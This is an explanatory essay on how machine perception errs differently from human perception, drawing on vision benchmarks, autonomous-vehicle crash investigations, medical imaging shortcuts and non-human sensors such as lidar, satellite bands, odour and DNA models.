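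None of these explanations implies that the weakness is permanent. When Liu and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-VL-8B, on 420,000 questions about simulated homes, its accuracy on new simulated scenes rose from 47% to 76%, above the human score. It also gained 17 points on the photographs of real tables, which it had not trained on. The model's design had not changed, so much of its weakness must have come from a lack of suitable training.

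### Whether the mistakes are scattered

The security expert Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders argued in *AI Mistakes Are Very Different from Human Mistakes* (2025) that we know how to handle human error because it follows a pattern. People tend to make mistakes at the edge of their knowledge, their mistakes cluster in the same areas, and they often say when they are unsure. Schneier and Sanders wrote that a language model's mistakes seem to occur at random, and that the model sounds as confident when it is wrong as when it is right.

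Mistakes on pictures tend to cluster, which weakens the claim that the mistakes are scattered. In Humanity's First Exam, most wrong answers involved vision, and they were concentrated in a small share of the families. In an earlier round of results for HumanSightBench, the questions that none of the eight models solved in any of three tries made up 16% of the whole collection but 62% of the counting questions. These results make it fairly easy to predict that a model will have more trouble with a crowd of small objects than with the shape of a single one.

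The mistakes cluster in places where people wouldn't look for them. We expect someone who can solve hard mathematics problems to be able to count mugs, because nobody learns advanced mathematics without learning to count. So a model's mistakes will seem random to a user who judges it by human standards, at least until someone has worked out where they cluster.

The second part of the claim, that people signal their mistakes, is weaker than it sounds. In Humanity's Sixth Sense, the 20 people also reported how sure they were. They were right on 85.7% of the 63 tasks they were unsure about and 94.1% of the 459 they were sure about. They therefore signalled about 9 mistakes and gave no warning of about 27, three quarters of the total. However, the reviewers had already removed tasks on which people disagreed, and people would have been most likely to admit that they didn't know the answer to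 those.

A different sign that a model may be wrong is that it changes its answer when someone asks again. For the picture with 106 matching rings, GPT-6 Astra answered 56, then 78, then 121, which differ too much for any of them to be trusted. But asking again doesn't reveal errors that come from expectation. The wrong answer "Grito" came back every time. Another picture showed a cartoon fox that faces forwards but looks to the left, and all four models said on all three tries that it was looking "toward the observer."

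It isn't clear how many mistakes are of each kind. In Humanity's First Exam, the average of 3.4 wrong answers in a failed set of 16 could mean that a model usually fails one of the four variants, or that it occasionally makes mistakes on all of them. Asking again would help much more in the second case.

### When different models give the same wrong answer

Asking a second model can also catch a mistake, but only if that model doesn't make the same one. If the eight models in HumanSightBench had failed independently, at the rates in the final results, all eight would have failed on about 0.5% of the questions. In the earlier results, the share was 16%, and the change between the two sets of results can't explain so large a gap. Some overlap is expected because some pictures are harder for any perceiver, and removing questions that models had mastered will have increased it.

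Models also tend to fail a task for the same reason. Guo and colleagues found that when at least five models got a task wrong, typically 80% of those models had failed from the same cause. Their answers could still differ, since two models can miss the same detail and then guess differently.

Elliot Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often language models give the same wrong answer, using results from more than 350 models. On one collection of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong option 60% of the time. With four options, random choices among the three wrong ones would match a third of the time. Models from the same company or with the same design agreed more, but the larger and more accurate models made similar errors even when they came from different companies and had different designs.

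Some wrong options are more tempting than others, and people would often choose the same ones, so the 60% isn't all due to something peculiar to machines. A mistake in the answer key would also make good models appear to share an error. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel et al., 2025) corrected for the agreement that accuracy alone would produce, and still found that models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable. Both studies relied mainly on text, so they don't show how strong the effect is for pictures.

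Similar mistakes are a particular problem when one model checks another, which is a reason to combine machine judgements with human ones. Goel and colleagues found that a model acting as a judge gives higher marks to models that resemble it. Language models also graded the answers in two of the picture tests, with Claude Opus 5 as the judge for Humanity's Sixth Sense and DeepSeek-V3.2 for HumanSightBench. These judges were given correct answers written by people, which leaves much less room for a shared mistake than having to work out the answers themselves.

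## Mistakes recorded when machines perceive at work

A wrong answer on one of these tests harms nobody, but people can be hurt when cars, security cameras or hospital software misread what is in front of them. After a crash, investigators can often obtain everything the car's sensors recorded and work out how its software interpreted the data. They only investigate reported incidents, usually ones that ended badly, so they can explain why a mistake happened but not how common it is.

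### A woman pushing a bicycle

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car operated by Uber hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board reconstructed the last seconds in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The car was a Volvo with Uber's own driving software, eight radars, eleven cameras and a lidar, which measures distance with laser light. A human operator sat behind the wheel to take over in an emergency.

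The software labelled each object as a vehicle, pedestrian, bicycle or "other". Most labels came with a typical goal, such as following the lane, which the software combined with the object's earlier positions to predict its path. Whenever the label changed, the software stopped using the earlier positions. An object labelled "other" had no goal, so the software treated it as standing still.

| Seconds before impact | Label for Herzberg | Predicted path |
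|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Standing still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Standing still or along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Standing still, partly in the car's way |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, fully in its way |

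Herzberg was walking across the road throughout, but each time the software changed its label for her, it lost the evidence that she was crossing. It never labelled her a pedestrian. Even that label might not have been enough, because the software was not set up to predict that pedestrians would cross unless they were near a crosswalk. It could have predicted her path only from her speed, after keeping the same label for long enough.

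By 1.2 seconds before impact, the car could no longer steer around her. The software then delayed braking for one second. Uber had added this delay because false alarms might otherwise make the car brake violently for no reason. By then a collision was unavoidable, and the software was designed to slow the car only gradually in that situation. The car hit her at 39 mph.

A person who can't tell whether a distant shape is a car or a bicycle can still see one thing crossing the road. Machines can do this too. The network that Aw and colleagues trained on children's video followed moving objects without having names for them. Uber's software failed to do this because of a rule programmers had written, not something a network had learned. The car was about 243 feet away 3.9 seconds before impact and could have stopped in roughly 140 feet within its normal braking limits. Uber later changed the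 software to keep an object's earlier positions when the object's label changes. According to Fortune (2019), the company told the NTSB that the new version would have started braking for Herzberg more than four seconds before the impact.

The NTSB nevertheless named a human failure as the probable cause. The operator had been looking at her phone, and if she had been watching the road, she would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its force. Uber had also deactivated the Volvo's own emergency braking. The crash is clear evidence of a strange perceptual error, but attributing the death to that error alone would be misleading.

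### A collision the car misread

On 2 October 2023, a Nissan with a human driver hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi. Cruise, the company that ran the taxi, commissioned reports from a law firm and from the engineering consultancy Exponent. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) combines the timelines from both reports.

The taxi had tracked the woman as she crossed its lane and stopped in the next one. Its predicted paths for her and the Nissan were consistent with a collision, but its software did not account for that possibility. After the Nissan hit her, the taxi tracked her only intermittently. She entered the taxi's lane 0.78 seconds before it hit her, and braking immediately would have avoided hitting her. Few people could have reacted that quickly, but someone who had just seen a car hit a pedestrian a few feet away might well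 have braked earlier, and Exponent accepted that at least some drivers would have.

It is harder to imagine a person doing what the taxi did next. The woman was so close that the taxi's body hid much of her from the lidar, and the software classified the impact as a side collision, for which it was programmed to pull over. About a twentieth of a second after stopping, the taxi moved off again with the woman underneath and dragged her for 20 feet. Her feet and lower legs were in a side camera's view throughout, but the software detected legs only briefly and didn't label or track them. The taxi stopped only because a slipping wheel triggered a fault response. Otherwise, it might have continued for up to 100 feet.

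Cruise added that the map was wrong, so the software did not recognise that the taxi was already in the outermost lane and did not need to pull over. Exponent's report concluded that an alert human driver would have known there had been an impact and would not have driven on without checking. The taxi had recorded a pedestrian close by, an impact and a wheel that would not turn properly, but its software could not infer from these that she was under the car.

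The human driver's behaviour was bad in more familiar ways. The Nissan hit the woman without braking first, and its driver then fled.

### Driving past school buses

In the United States, drivers generally have to stop for a school bus with flashing red lights and an extended stop arm. In autumn 2025, cars from Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, repeatedly stopped for such buses and then drove on too early. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) described one case in Atlanta in which a car steered around the front of the bus, close to children who were getting off.

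Waymo explained the cause in its filing with the regulator, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Its software includes a rule against blocking buses and other priority vehicles. A release that most of the fleet received in mid-September changed how the software predicts other road users' intentions. As a result, a car waiting for a school bus would sometimes calculate that it was in the bus's way and drive off to make room. People who pass school buses usually do so because they are impatient or not paying attention, and rarely to make room for the bus.

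Waymo corrected the software in November and recalled 3,067 vehicles in December, but the violations continued. Blad (2026) reported in *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* that by late January, the Austin school district had recorded 23 violations and Atlanta's schools had recorded nine.

In one of the later cases, the mistake came from a person. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives the NTSB's preliminary findings on an incident in Austin on 12 January. A Waymo car stopped for the bus and sent a query to a remote worker in Michigan about whether it was a school bus with active signals. The worker wrongly answered "No", and the car drove on. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, four of them while the Waymo car was still waiting.

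In November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the repair had worked, because most of the incidents it knew of came after it, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). Waymo replied that it had received no citations since March, The Straits Times reported in *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*.

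Nobody has reported a collision in these incidents, and people also pass school buses illegally. In CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses*, Waymo says human drivers in Austin commit more than 10,000 violations a year. Waymo's cars committed 23, but people drive far more miles there. School Bus Fleet cites a national estimate of 39.3 million violations a year, or about 12 for every million miles that Americans drive. Waymo says its cars had driven 10.7 million miles in Austin without a human driver by the end of 2025, which gives about two violations per million miles. The rate during the school year must have been higher, because many of those miles came before it started.

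Violations per mile is also a poor measure here, because people drive most of their miles at times and places with no stopped school buses. A fair comparison would divide violations by the number of stopped school buses each kind of driver encountered.

### The same mistake in many cars

Waymo's cars share their software, so they can all make the same mistake, whereas if one taxi driver misjudges a row of traffic cones, the next will probably get it right. On 18 May 2026, seven Waymo cars drove between cones into closed freeway lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area, according to *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which Waymo also filed with NHTSA. In April, its cars had driven past ramp-closure signs into construction zones in Phoenix six times, five of them on one day. Waymo said the software had failed to recognise the construction zone, given too much weight to avoiding other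 hazards, or both.

A shared mistake is also easier to correct, because one update can reach every car. Waymo started updating the software in mid-June and finished within two weeks.

Some of the recorded mistakes look like human ones. People regularly drive into flood water, and an empty Waymo car did so in April 2026. The car detected water that it might not be able to cross, slowed down and drove in anyway, according to *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026).

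### Fewer crashes and different crashes

Despite these cases, crash rates suggest that driverless cars are less dangerous than human drivers. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by insurers, compared Waymo's cars with human drivers in four cities from 2021 to 2024. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports that Waymo's cars had 68% fewer crashes per mile, counting only those that a person would typically report to the police. Smart Cities Dive gives the rates as 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for people.

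Waymo's rate comes from 64 crashes in about 50 million miles, according to Carrier Management (2026). With so few crashes, chance alone means the true reduction could be anywhere from about 60% to 76%. Results varied by city, from 76% fewer crashes in Phoenix to 4% more in Austin, where the sample was small. Waymo's driverless cars did not use freeways during the study, although 22% of human drivers' police-reported crashes happen there (Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). The crash rates therefore don't measure how the cars perform on freeways, which may explain why the cones came as a surprise in 2026.

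The most detailed peer-reviewed comparison is *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), by Kusano and colleagues, which covers 56.7 million miles. Several of its authors work for Waymo. According to Human Progress, it found that Waymo's cars had 96% fewer injury crashes at intersections than human drivers, 92% fewer crashes with pedestrians and 82% fewer with cyclists.

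Fifty million miles is too few to compare death rates, since Americans drive roughly 80 million miles for every road death. Waymo's own figures, reported by EVwire, now cover 220 million miles and show 94% fewer crashes with serious injuries than its human benchmark, a difference of 45 crashes. That implies Waymo had about three such crashes, compared with 48 expected under the benchmark.

Comparing crash totals can hide differences in the kinds of crash. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) compared the mix of crash types among automated and human-driven cars. This method doesn't require mileage, so it can include every company that reports to NHTSA. The share of crashes that involved a single vehicle was 19% to 56% as large for driverless cars as for human drivers, depending on the definitions used. In the more serious rear-end crashes, driverless cars hit the vehicle ahead about 12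 times for every 100 times another vehicle hit them from behind. For human drivers, the two numbers are equal.

Jang also found several ways the federal records can mislead. About half of the driverless cars that crashed had nobody inside to injure, which accounted for about 42% of the apparent difference between human drivers and driverless cars in how often crashes caused injuries. The companies also write the descriptions of their own crashes. The recorded point of contact implied that the automated car had hit the other vehicle in 26 cases, but a language model classified only seven that way from the companies' descriptions.

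Rates are even harder to calculate from collections of news reports and complaints. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) uses one such collection to calculate 1.67 incidents per million automated miles, and gives a figure of about 2.1 police-reported crashes per million miles for human drivers. But the incidents include near misses and software faults, and they come from many places, while the automated miles were driven only in California.

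A crash can look different when compared with what a human driver would have done. In January 2026, a Waymo car hit a child who ran out from behind a double-parked car near a school in Santa Monica, leaving her with minor injuries. The car had braked from 17 mph to under 6 mph before hitting her. Blad reported that, according to Waymo's model, an attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph. But the model starts with a driver already going 17 mph, and a cautious person might have driven more slowly past a school with children around.

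### A crisp packet and a gun alarm

On 20 October 2025, police officers handcuffed a 16-year-old at gunpoint outside a high school in Baltimore County, Maryland. Software that searches security camera footage for weapons had mistaken his crumpled crisp packet for a gun.

The software's alert first went to the school district's security staff, who looked at the pictures, found no gun and cancelled the alert. This human check had worked, but the principal did not realise the alert had been cancelled and contacted the school's police officer, who called for more officers. Omnilert, which makes the software, said the system had functioned as intended, since it is meant to flag a possible weapon quickly and leave the decision to people.

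We can't say how unusual the mistake was without knowing how many objects the cameras scan and how many false alarms they raise. Even a very accurate detector will mostly raise false alarms if guns are rare enough. Suppose one in a million objects that pupils carry is a gun, and the software finds every gun but mistakes one harmless object in 10,000 for one. It will raise about 100 false alarms for every gun it finds. A person watching the same footage might make the same mistake, but would probably look again before calling anyone.

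### Screening for breast cancer

Medicine has better evidence than security, because researchers can assign patients to different procedures at random. The MASAI trial did this with about 106,000 women who attended breast screening in Sweden. For half of them, two radiologists read each set of X-rays, as is standard in Europe. For the other half, software gave the X-rays a risk score from 1 to 10. Two radiologists read those with a score of 10, and one read the rest. The software also marked suspicious areas in the higher-risk X-rays.

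Results from 2025 showed that screening with the software found 29% more cancers than screening without it, with 44% less reading for the radiologists and almost no increase in false alarms. Some of the additional cancers might never have caused harm, so finding more isn't necessarily better. The main results, published in *The Lancet* in January 2026, therefore counted interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next appointment. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women with the software and 1.76 without it. That difference could be due to chance, but the trial was designed to show that screening with the software was not meaningfully worse, and it did. Screening detected 80.5% of the cancers with the software and 73.8% without it.

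The trial tested people and software together, so it can't show how well the software would do alone. It also used one program in one country, and some other X-ray models have relied on shortcuts such as signs of which hospital took the picture.

### Why different mistakes are useful

A second reader helps most if it makes different mistakes from the first. Suppose two readers each miss a share *m* of the cancers. We can use error consistency, the measure of shared mistakes from the picture experiments, to calculate how many they both miss:

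share missed by both = m × m + error consistency × m × (1 − m)

If two readers each miss 20% of cases and their errors are independent, their error consistency is 0 and both miss the same case only 4% of the time. If it is 1, they miss the same 20%, and the second reader catches nothing the first missed. With an error consistency of 0.331, the average between people on the pictures with conflicting shape and texture, both would miss about 9%. With 0.068, the value for people and ResNet-50, both would miss about 5%. A machine whose mistakes look strange to us may therefore be a better second reader than an equally accurate person.

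However, the two readers' false alarms also add up. If each reader independently flags 5% of healthy women by mistake, and the clinic calls back everyone flagged by either reader, it will call back almost 10% of healthy women.

Voting avoids some of this. With three independent judges who are each right 80% of the time, the majority is right in

0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 89.6%

of cases. But if one judge is much better than the others, a simple vote can do harm. A judge who is right 95% of the time, outvoted whenever two independent judges with 70% accuracy agree against it, belongs to a group that is right only 89% of the time. The group should then give the best judge's opinion more weight.

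Nikolas Zöller and colleagues (2025) tested groups that combined doctors and language models in *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes*. They used over 40,000 lists of possible diagnoses that doctors had given for more than 2,100 written medical cases, along with lists from five language models. Mixed groups were more accurate than groups of only doctors or only models. When the models missed the right diagnosis, doctors often knew it. Wrong answers also tend to differ from one another because there are so many possible diagnoses, so the right answer is easier to pick out when several members give it.

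Those models are now old, and nobody in the study examined a patient. The doctors' contribution could shrink as models improve, especially in a group that gives every opinion equal weight. Adding more models would not obviously make up for removing doctors, because models make many of the same mistakes as each other.

### Trust after a strange mistake

A useful second opinion doesn't help if nobody trusts it. *Improving Model Safety by Targeted Error Correction* (Mohammadi-Seif and Baeza-Yates, 2026) summarises earlier research as showing that people react much more negatively to unnatural mistakes than to those that resemble human reasoning.

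The best-known study of this reaction supports only part of that claim. In 2015, Berkeley Dietvorst and colleagues found that people who had watched a forecasting program make mistakes became less willing to rely on it, even if they had also seen it do better than a person. But those mistakes were ordinary forecasting errors, not strange ones. A 2006 experiment by Poornima Madhavan and colleagues comes closer to supporting the full claim. People using an automated aid to detect targets trusted it less if it failed on targets they found easy than if it failed on difficult ones.

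This reaction makes sense with a human colleague, because someone who fails at easy tasks will usually fail at hard ones too. With a machine, it can lead people to give up an aid that does most of the job better than they do. But a strange mistake can also be a good reason for distrust, since thousands of other machines may be running the same software. The Austin school district asked Waymo to stop driving while school buses were operating, and the company refused. The request was reasonable because violations had continued after the repair, even if Waymo's cars crash less often than human drivers overall.

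Mohammadi-Seif and Baeza-Yates try to remove such mistakes with a second program that checks the probabilities the first one gives each possible answer for warning signs. With photographs of skin lesions, this reduced confusions between benign and malignant lesions by 34%. With photographs of pets, where the first program had confused cats and dogs in about 10% of cases, it removed only about 8% of the confusions. They call both kinds of error "non-human", although they accept that people may also make some of the mistakes with skin lesions. For skin lesions, they use the term for the mistakes that could do the most harm, whether or not a doctor would make them.

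## Machines that read signals people cannot

Medicine offers some of the clearest cases of machines getting more from a picture than people do. Hospitals have stored millions of images together with facts about the patients, and a neural network can search the images for any pattern that correlates with those facts, including patterns no doctor has looked for.

### A patient's sex in a photograph of the retina

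Eye doctors photograph the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye, to check for disease. Poplin, Varadarajan and colleagues (2017), in *Predicting Cardiovascular Risk Factors from Retinal Fundus Photographs using Deep Learning*, showed that a neural network can tell from these photographs whether a patient is a man or a woman, which eye doctors can't do. They trained it on photographs from 284,335 patients and tested it on about 13,000 others.

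The network distinguished men from women with an AUC of 0.97. The AUC here is the chance that the network gives a randomly chosen man a higher "male" score than a randomly chosen woman, so guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect network 1. The network's age estimates were off by 3.3 years on average, compared with 7.1 years for always guessing the average age. Its estimates of body mass index were hardly better than always guessing the average.

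Other networks have done worse outside the collections they learned from. The network in *Predicting sex from retinal fundus photographs using automated deep learning* identified sex correctly in 86.5% of new photographs from its own collection and 78.6% of photographs from an eye hospital. Its accuracy was only 69.4% when disease affected the fovea, the centre of the retina. Munk, Kurmann and colleagues (2021), in *Assessment of patient specific information in the wild on fundus photography*, reported an AUC of 0.80 for a mixed group of hospital patients.

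In *Artificial intelligence, explainability, and the scientific method*, Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues tried to find out what such networks use to tell men's retinas from women's. They trained one, mapped the areas that most influenced its answers, and made 14 guesses about how the retinas differ. Nine held up on 100 new photographs, and five of those held up again on another 400. Men's blood vessels were longer in total, had more branches and junctions, and covered more of the upper part of the retina on the side nearest the temple. The area around the optic disc, where the nerve leaves the eye, was darker in men.

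The team then taught these differences to 26 eye doctors, who had previously done no better than chance at identifying a patient's sex. After a short training session, they got about 66% right, according to VCHRI's *novel ai model explains retinal sex difference* (2024), an article from the Vancouver research institute involved. So the doctors could already see at least part of the signal, but they had no reason to learn it because the patient's sex is in the file.

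The five differences probably don't explain the AUC of 0.97. The network that suggested them learned from only 3,306 photographs and reached an AUC of 0.73 (table in Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues, 2025, *AI-Assisted identification of sex-specific patterns in diabetic retinopathy using retinal fundus images*). Poplin's network learned from about 1.8 million and may have found much fainter patterns. In March 2026, *Association between fundus sex index and hypertension, diabetes mellitus, and smoking* still described the features behind the prediction as elusive.

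### Self-reported race in an X-ray

Radiologists generally assumed that an X-ray doesn't reveal a patient's race. Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022), in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, trained networks on chest X-rays labelled with patients' self-reported race. The networks identified race with an AUC between 0.94 and 0.99 on new X-rays from the same collections, and above 0.9 on X-rays from other hospitals. The team treated race as a social category, not a biological one, and included only Asian, Black and White patients.

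They then degraded the X-rays to find where the information was:

- With pictures of 160 by 160 pixels or more, the AUC was above 0.95. It was still better than chance at 4 by 4 pixels.
- Added noise brought it down to between 0.74 and 0.80, and blur to between 0.64 and 0.72.
- A filter that keeps only fine detail left it high even when the radiologists on the team could no longer tell that the picture was an X-ray.
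- In most cases, one ninth of the picture worked almost as well as the whole.

Blurring the images weakened the signal considerably, but the signal is spread across the whole image and across both coarse and fine detail. The obvious explanations accounted for it poorly. Body mass index alone gave an AUC of 0.55, and age, sex, disease and build combined gave 0.65. Removing the brightest areas, which are mostly bone, made little difference.

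Later studies have found several partial causes. Burns, Zaiman and colleagues (2023), in *Ability of artificial intelligence to identify self-reported race in chest x-ray*, discarded all shapes and kept only the percentage of pixels at each level of grey. This gave an AUC of 0.77 at best. The way technicians take the picture also matters. In the collection described in *Using generative AI to investigate medical imagery models and datasets* (2023), the beam entered from the front in 76% of White patients' X-rays and 69% of Black patients'. That difference alone would give an AUC of only about 0.54, though a network can combine many small differences. In heart scans, *An investigation into the causes of race bias* found most of the signal outside the heart, such as in the fat under the skin and in flaws in the image.

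*RadDiff* (2026) concludes that non-biological factors largely drive these predictions. That may be true, but nobody has yet explained the full signal. When Burns and colleagues used whole X-rays from one scanner model with similar settings, the AUC was still 0.99.

A network that can learn race from an X-ray doesn't necessarily use it when looking for disease. Sutariya and Petersen (2026), in *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness*, trained networks only to diagnose disease, then tested how well a small added program could identify race from the networks' internal numbers. Its AUC was just 0.64, and 0.62 on X-rays from another hospital. Cropping that hospital's X-rays to the lungs lowered the AUC to 0.59, and the networks still diagnosed disease almost as well.

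However, Inside Precision Medicine describes a study of networks that diagnose chest conditions. The networks that were better at predicting race and sex also had larger gaps in accuracy between groups. This is a correlation, and Sutariya and Petersen cite earlier work in which gaps in diagnosis tended to disappear after researchers allowed for age, sex and the mix of diseases.

### Reading the hospital and not the lungs

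A network that can pick up such faint patterns will also pick up useless ones. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, trained a network on X-rays from two American hospital systems. At Mount Sinai in New York, 34% of the X-rays showed signs of pneumonia, compared with 1.2% at the National Institutes of Health (NIH). About 92% of the X-rays with pneumonia therefore came from Mount Sinai, and about 80% of those without came from the NIH. Someone who ignored the lungs and simply called every Mount Sinai patient more likely to be ill would get

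AUC = 0.92 × 0.80 + ½ × (0.92 × 0.20 + 0.08 × 0.80) ≈ 0.86

The first term covers pairs in which the ill patient is from Mount Sinai and the healthy one is from the NIH. The second covers pairs from the same hospital, where this method does no better than chance.

The network scored 0.93 on new X-rays from the two hospitals together, but only 0.81 on those from Mount Sinai alone and 0.73 on those from the NIH alone. Another network, trained to identify which hospital an X-ray came from, was right more than 99.9% of the time for both. One clue was a metal marker that technicians place in the corner of the image to show left and right, but most parts of the image were enough to identify the NIH.

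Zech and colleagues also tested the explanation by changing the training data. When both hospitals had the same rate of pneumonia, the AUC was 0.74 on their X-rays and 0.73 on those from a third hospital system, in Indiana. When nearly all the pneumonia cases came from Mount Sinai, the AUC rose to 0.90 on the first two hospitals' X-rays and fell to 0.64 in Indiana. The network scored higher at the first two hospitals because it had learned something that didn't help elsewhere.

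During the COVID-19 pandemic, developers often trained networks on X-rays of infected patients from one source and X-rays of other people from another, so any difference between the sources predicted the disease perfectly. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, trained networks this way and found that the networks lost half of their predictive performance on X-rays from new hospitals. When the team swapped the left-right markers between an infected patient's X-ray and an uninfected patient's, the network's odds of COVID rose about a millionfold for the uninfected patient and fell by a factor of about 280 for the infected one. Swapping random patches of the same size had much less effect.

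Testing at another hospital doesn't catch every shortcut, because some work there too. DeGrave and colleagues point out that if more men than women have COVID in both places, a network can be more accurate in both by recognising sex. Even after researchers cropped the pictures to the lungs, the networks in *Discovery of a Generalization Gap of Convolutional Neural Networks* could still exploit the source of the data. Careful collection seems to help. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* tested for misleading differences in sharpness and contrast, and found them in a popular public COVID collection but not in three assembled by medical professionals.

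Networks that recognise a person's sex from an image of the retina learned to do so in the same way as networks that recognise which hospital an X-ray came from. We call the first result a discovery and the second a mistake because of what we wanted the networks to do.

### Measuring distance and speed

In all these cases people could at least look at the picture. Other machines start from measurements that no human sense provides.

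Lidar sends out a pulse of laser light and times the echo:

distance = speed of light × time ÷ 2

An echo after 200 billionths of a second means that something is 30 metres away. People have to work out such a distance from cues like size and perspective. Radar does the same with radio waves, and can also measure speed, because movement towards or away from the sensor changes the frequency of the echo:

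speed = change in frequency × wavelength ÷ 2

Car radars use waves about 3.9 millimetres long, so a change of 5,100 cycles per second in the echo's frequency means a speed of about 10 metres per second. The radar measures speed only along its line of sight. A pedestrian crossing straight in front of a car, as Elaine Herzberg was, has almost no speed in that direction.

The sensors supply points and speeds, and a network has to learn which of them belong to a cyclist. Developers train it on recorded drives in which people have drawn a box around each object, so people still decide what counts as an object, even though the sensors measure the distances. nuScenes, a widely used public collection, has 1,000 drives of 20 seconds each and about 1.4 million boxes. In its test, a detection counts if its centre is within a set distance of the centre of a box that a person drew, with limits ranging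 from half a metre to four metres.

Rain, fog and spray scatter lidar's light, and very dark surfaces return little of it. Radar works better in fog but tends to merge neighbouring objects. Developers disagree about how much these sensors add. Waymo's sixth-generation system has 13 cameras, four lidars and six radars, while Tesla relies on cameras.

### Light outside the visible range

The human eye has three types of colour receptor. Europe's Sentinel-2 satellites measure sunlight reflected from the ground in 13 bands, several of them in the infrared. Grass and green plastic can look alike to us, but living leaves reflect much more near-infrared light. A common index uses this:

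vegetation index = (near-infrared − red) ÷ (near-infrared + red)

If a lawn reflects 45% of near-infrared light and 5% of red, its index is 0.8. A plastic pitch that reflects 10% of near-infrared light and 5% of red has an index of 0.33.

Bands outside visible light don't always help. Patrick Helber and colleagues trained ResNet-50 to recognise ten types of land, such as forest and motorway, in EuroSAT, a collection of 27,000 labelled Sentinel-2 satellite pictures. It was right 98.6% of the time with red, green and blue, and 97.1% with three bands that included short-wave infrared. The network had first learned from ordinary photographs, which may have favoured visible light, and these types of land are fairly easy to tell apart by eye. Infrared should matter more for crops or minerals that look the same.

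Google DeepMind's AlphaEarth Foundations, released in July 2025, combines optical images, radar and other measurements. It learned by reconstructing measurements from these sources, and summarises each ten-metre square of land in 64 numbers for each year. With these numbers, researchers need only a few labelled places to map something like a crop. DeepMind reported errors about 24% lower on average than those of the other methods it tested on a range of such tasks. However, a yearly summary can easily miss a short flood, and the numbers for one square may combine a house, a hedge and part of a road.

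### Predicting a smell from a molecule

Smell is harder to map than colour. Chemists can't simply infer a molecule's smell from its structure, because adding one small group of atoms may leave the smell unchanged or remove it, as *Hierarchies of smell* showed again in July 2026.

Brian Lee and colleagues (2023), in *A principal odor map unifies diverse tasks in olfactory perception*, trained a network on about 5,000 molecules that experts had described with words such as "fruity" or "garlic". The network received each molecule as a diagram of atoms and bonds. It passed information between neighbouring atoms and produced a list of numbers that gave the molecule's position on a map of odours. Molecules that smell alike should be close together on the map, even if their structures differ.

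To check the map, 15 trained panellists smelled 400 molecules that the network had not learned from and rated how well 55 words described each one. For 53% of the molecules, the network's prediction was closer to the panel's average than the typical panellist's rating was. This is impressive, but the comparison somewhat favours the network, because it had learned to predict a consensus, while each panellist perceives smells a little differently. The network did well on garlic smells, which usually involve sulphur, and worse on musk, which comes from several very different kinds of molecule. It also handles only single molecules, not mixtures such as the smell of coffee, which contains hundreds.

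*Grounding olfactory perception in language*, published in March 2026, found that positions in DeepNose, a separately designed network, predict the map's positions quite well (the correlation was 0.85). This is weaker support than it seems, because both networks learned from some of the same descriptions. *DeepNose* lists the Good Scents and Leffingwell collections among its sources, and Lee's team used both.

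In this kind of machine smell, someone gives the network the identity of a molecule, and the network outputs the word a person would probably use for its smell. A machine could detect the molecules itself if engineers connected the network to a chemical sensor, but its categories would still be based on how people describe smells.

### Learning from proteins and DNA

Protein and DNA models learn from text that almost nobody can read. A protein is a chain of building blocks called amino acids, which biologists write as a string of letters. Meta trained its protein model ESM-2 by hiding some of the letters in millions of known proteins and having the model fill them in. Parts of a chain that touch when the protein folds tend to change together during evolution, so filling in the letters well requires learning something about the folded shape. Researchers checked shape predictions based on the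 model against existing laboratory measurements. The predictions were less accurate for proteins with few known relatives.

The Arc Institute's Evo 2 (2025) did much the same with DNA. It learned to predict the next letter from 9.3 trillion letters across all the main branches of life. Researchers can then score a mutation without any further training:

score = log probability of the changed sequence − log probability of the original

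A very negative score suggests harm, because evolution tends to remove harmful changes, so the model's training data will rarely include anything like them. The institute tested this kind of prediction on BRCA1, a gene in which some mutations greatly increase the risk of breast cancer. Researchers had already made thousands of changes to the gene in human cells and recorded which stopped it working. Evo 2 distinguished harmless from harmful mutations with over 90% accuracy.

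It does badly on viruses that infect people, because its developers left viruses of animals and plants out of its training data for safety. Google DeepMind's AlphaGenome, also from 2025, learned from laboratory measurements of gene activity. It can take in a million letters of DNA at once, but it has trouble predicting how DNA more than 100,000 letters away affects a gene.

### Whether reading a signal is sensing it

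Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the risks of AI, once proposed giving an AI a sense for program code. A DNA model has a sense for genes in the loosest meaning of the word, because it detects differences and its output depends on them, but the same is true of a thermostat and temperature.

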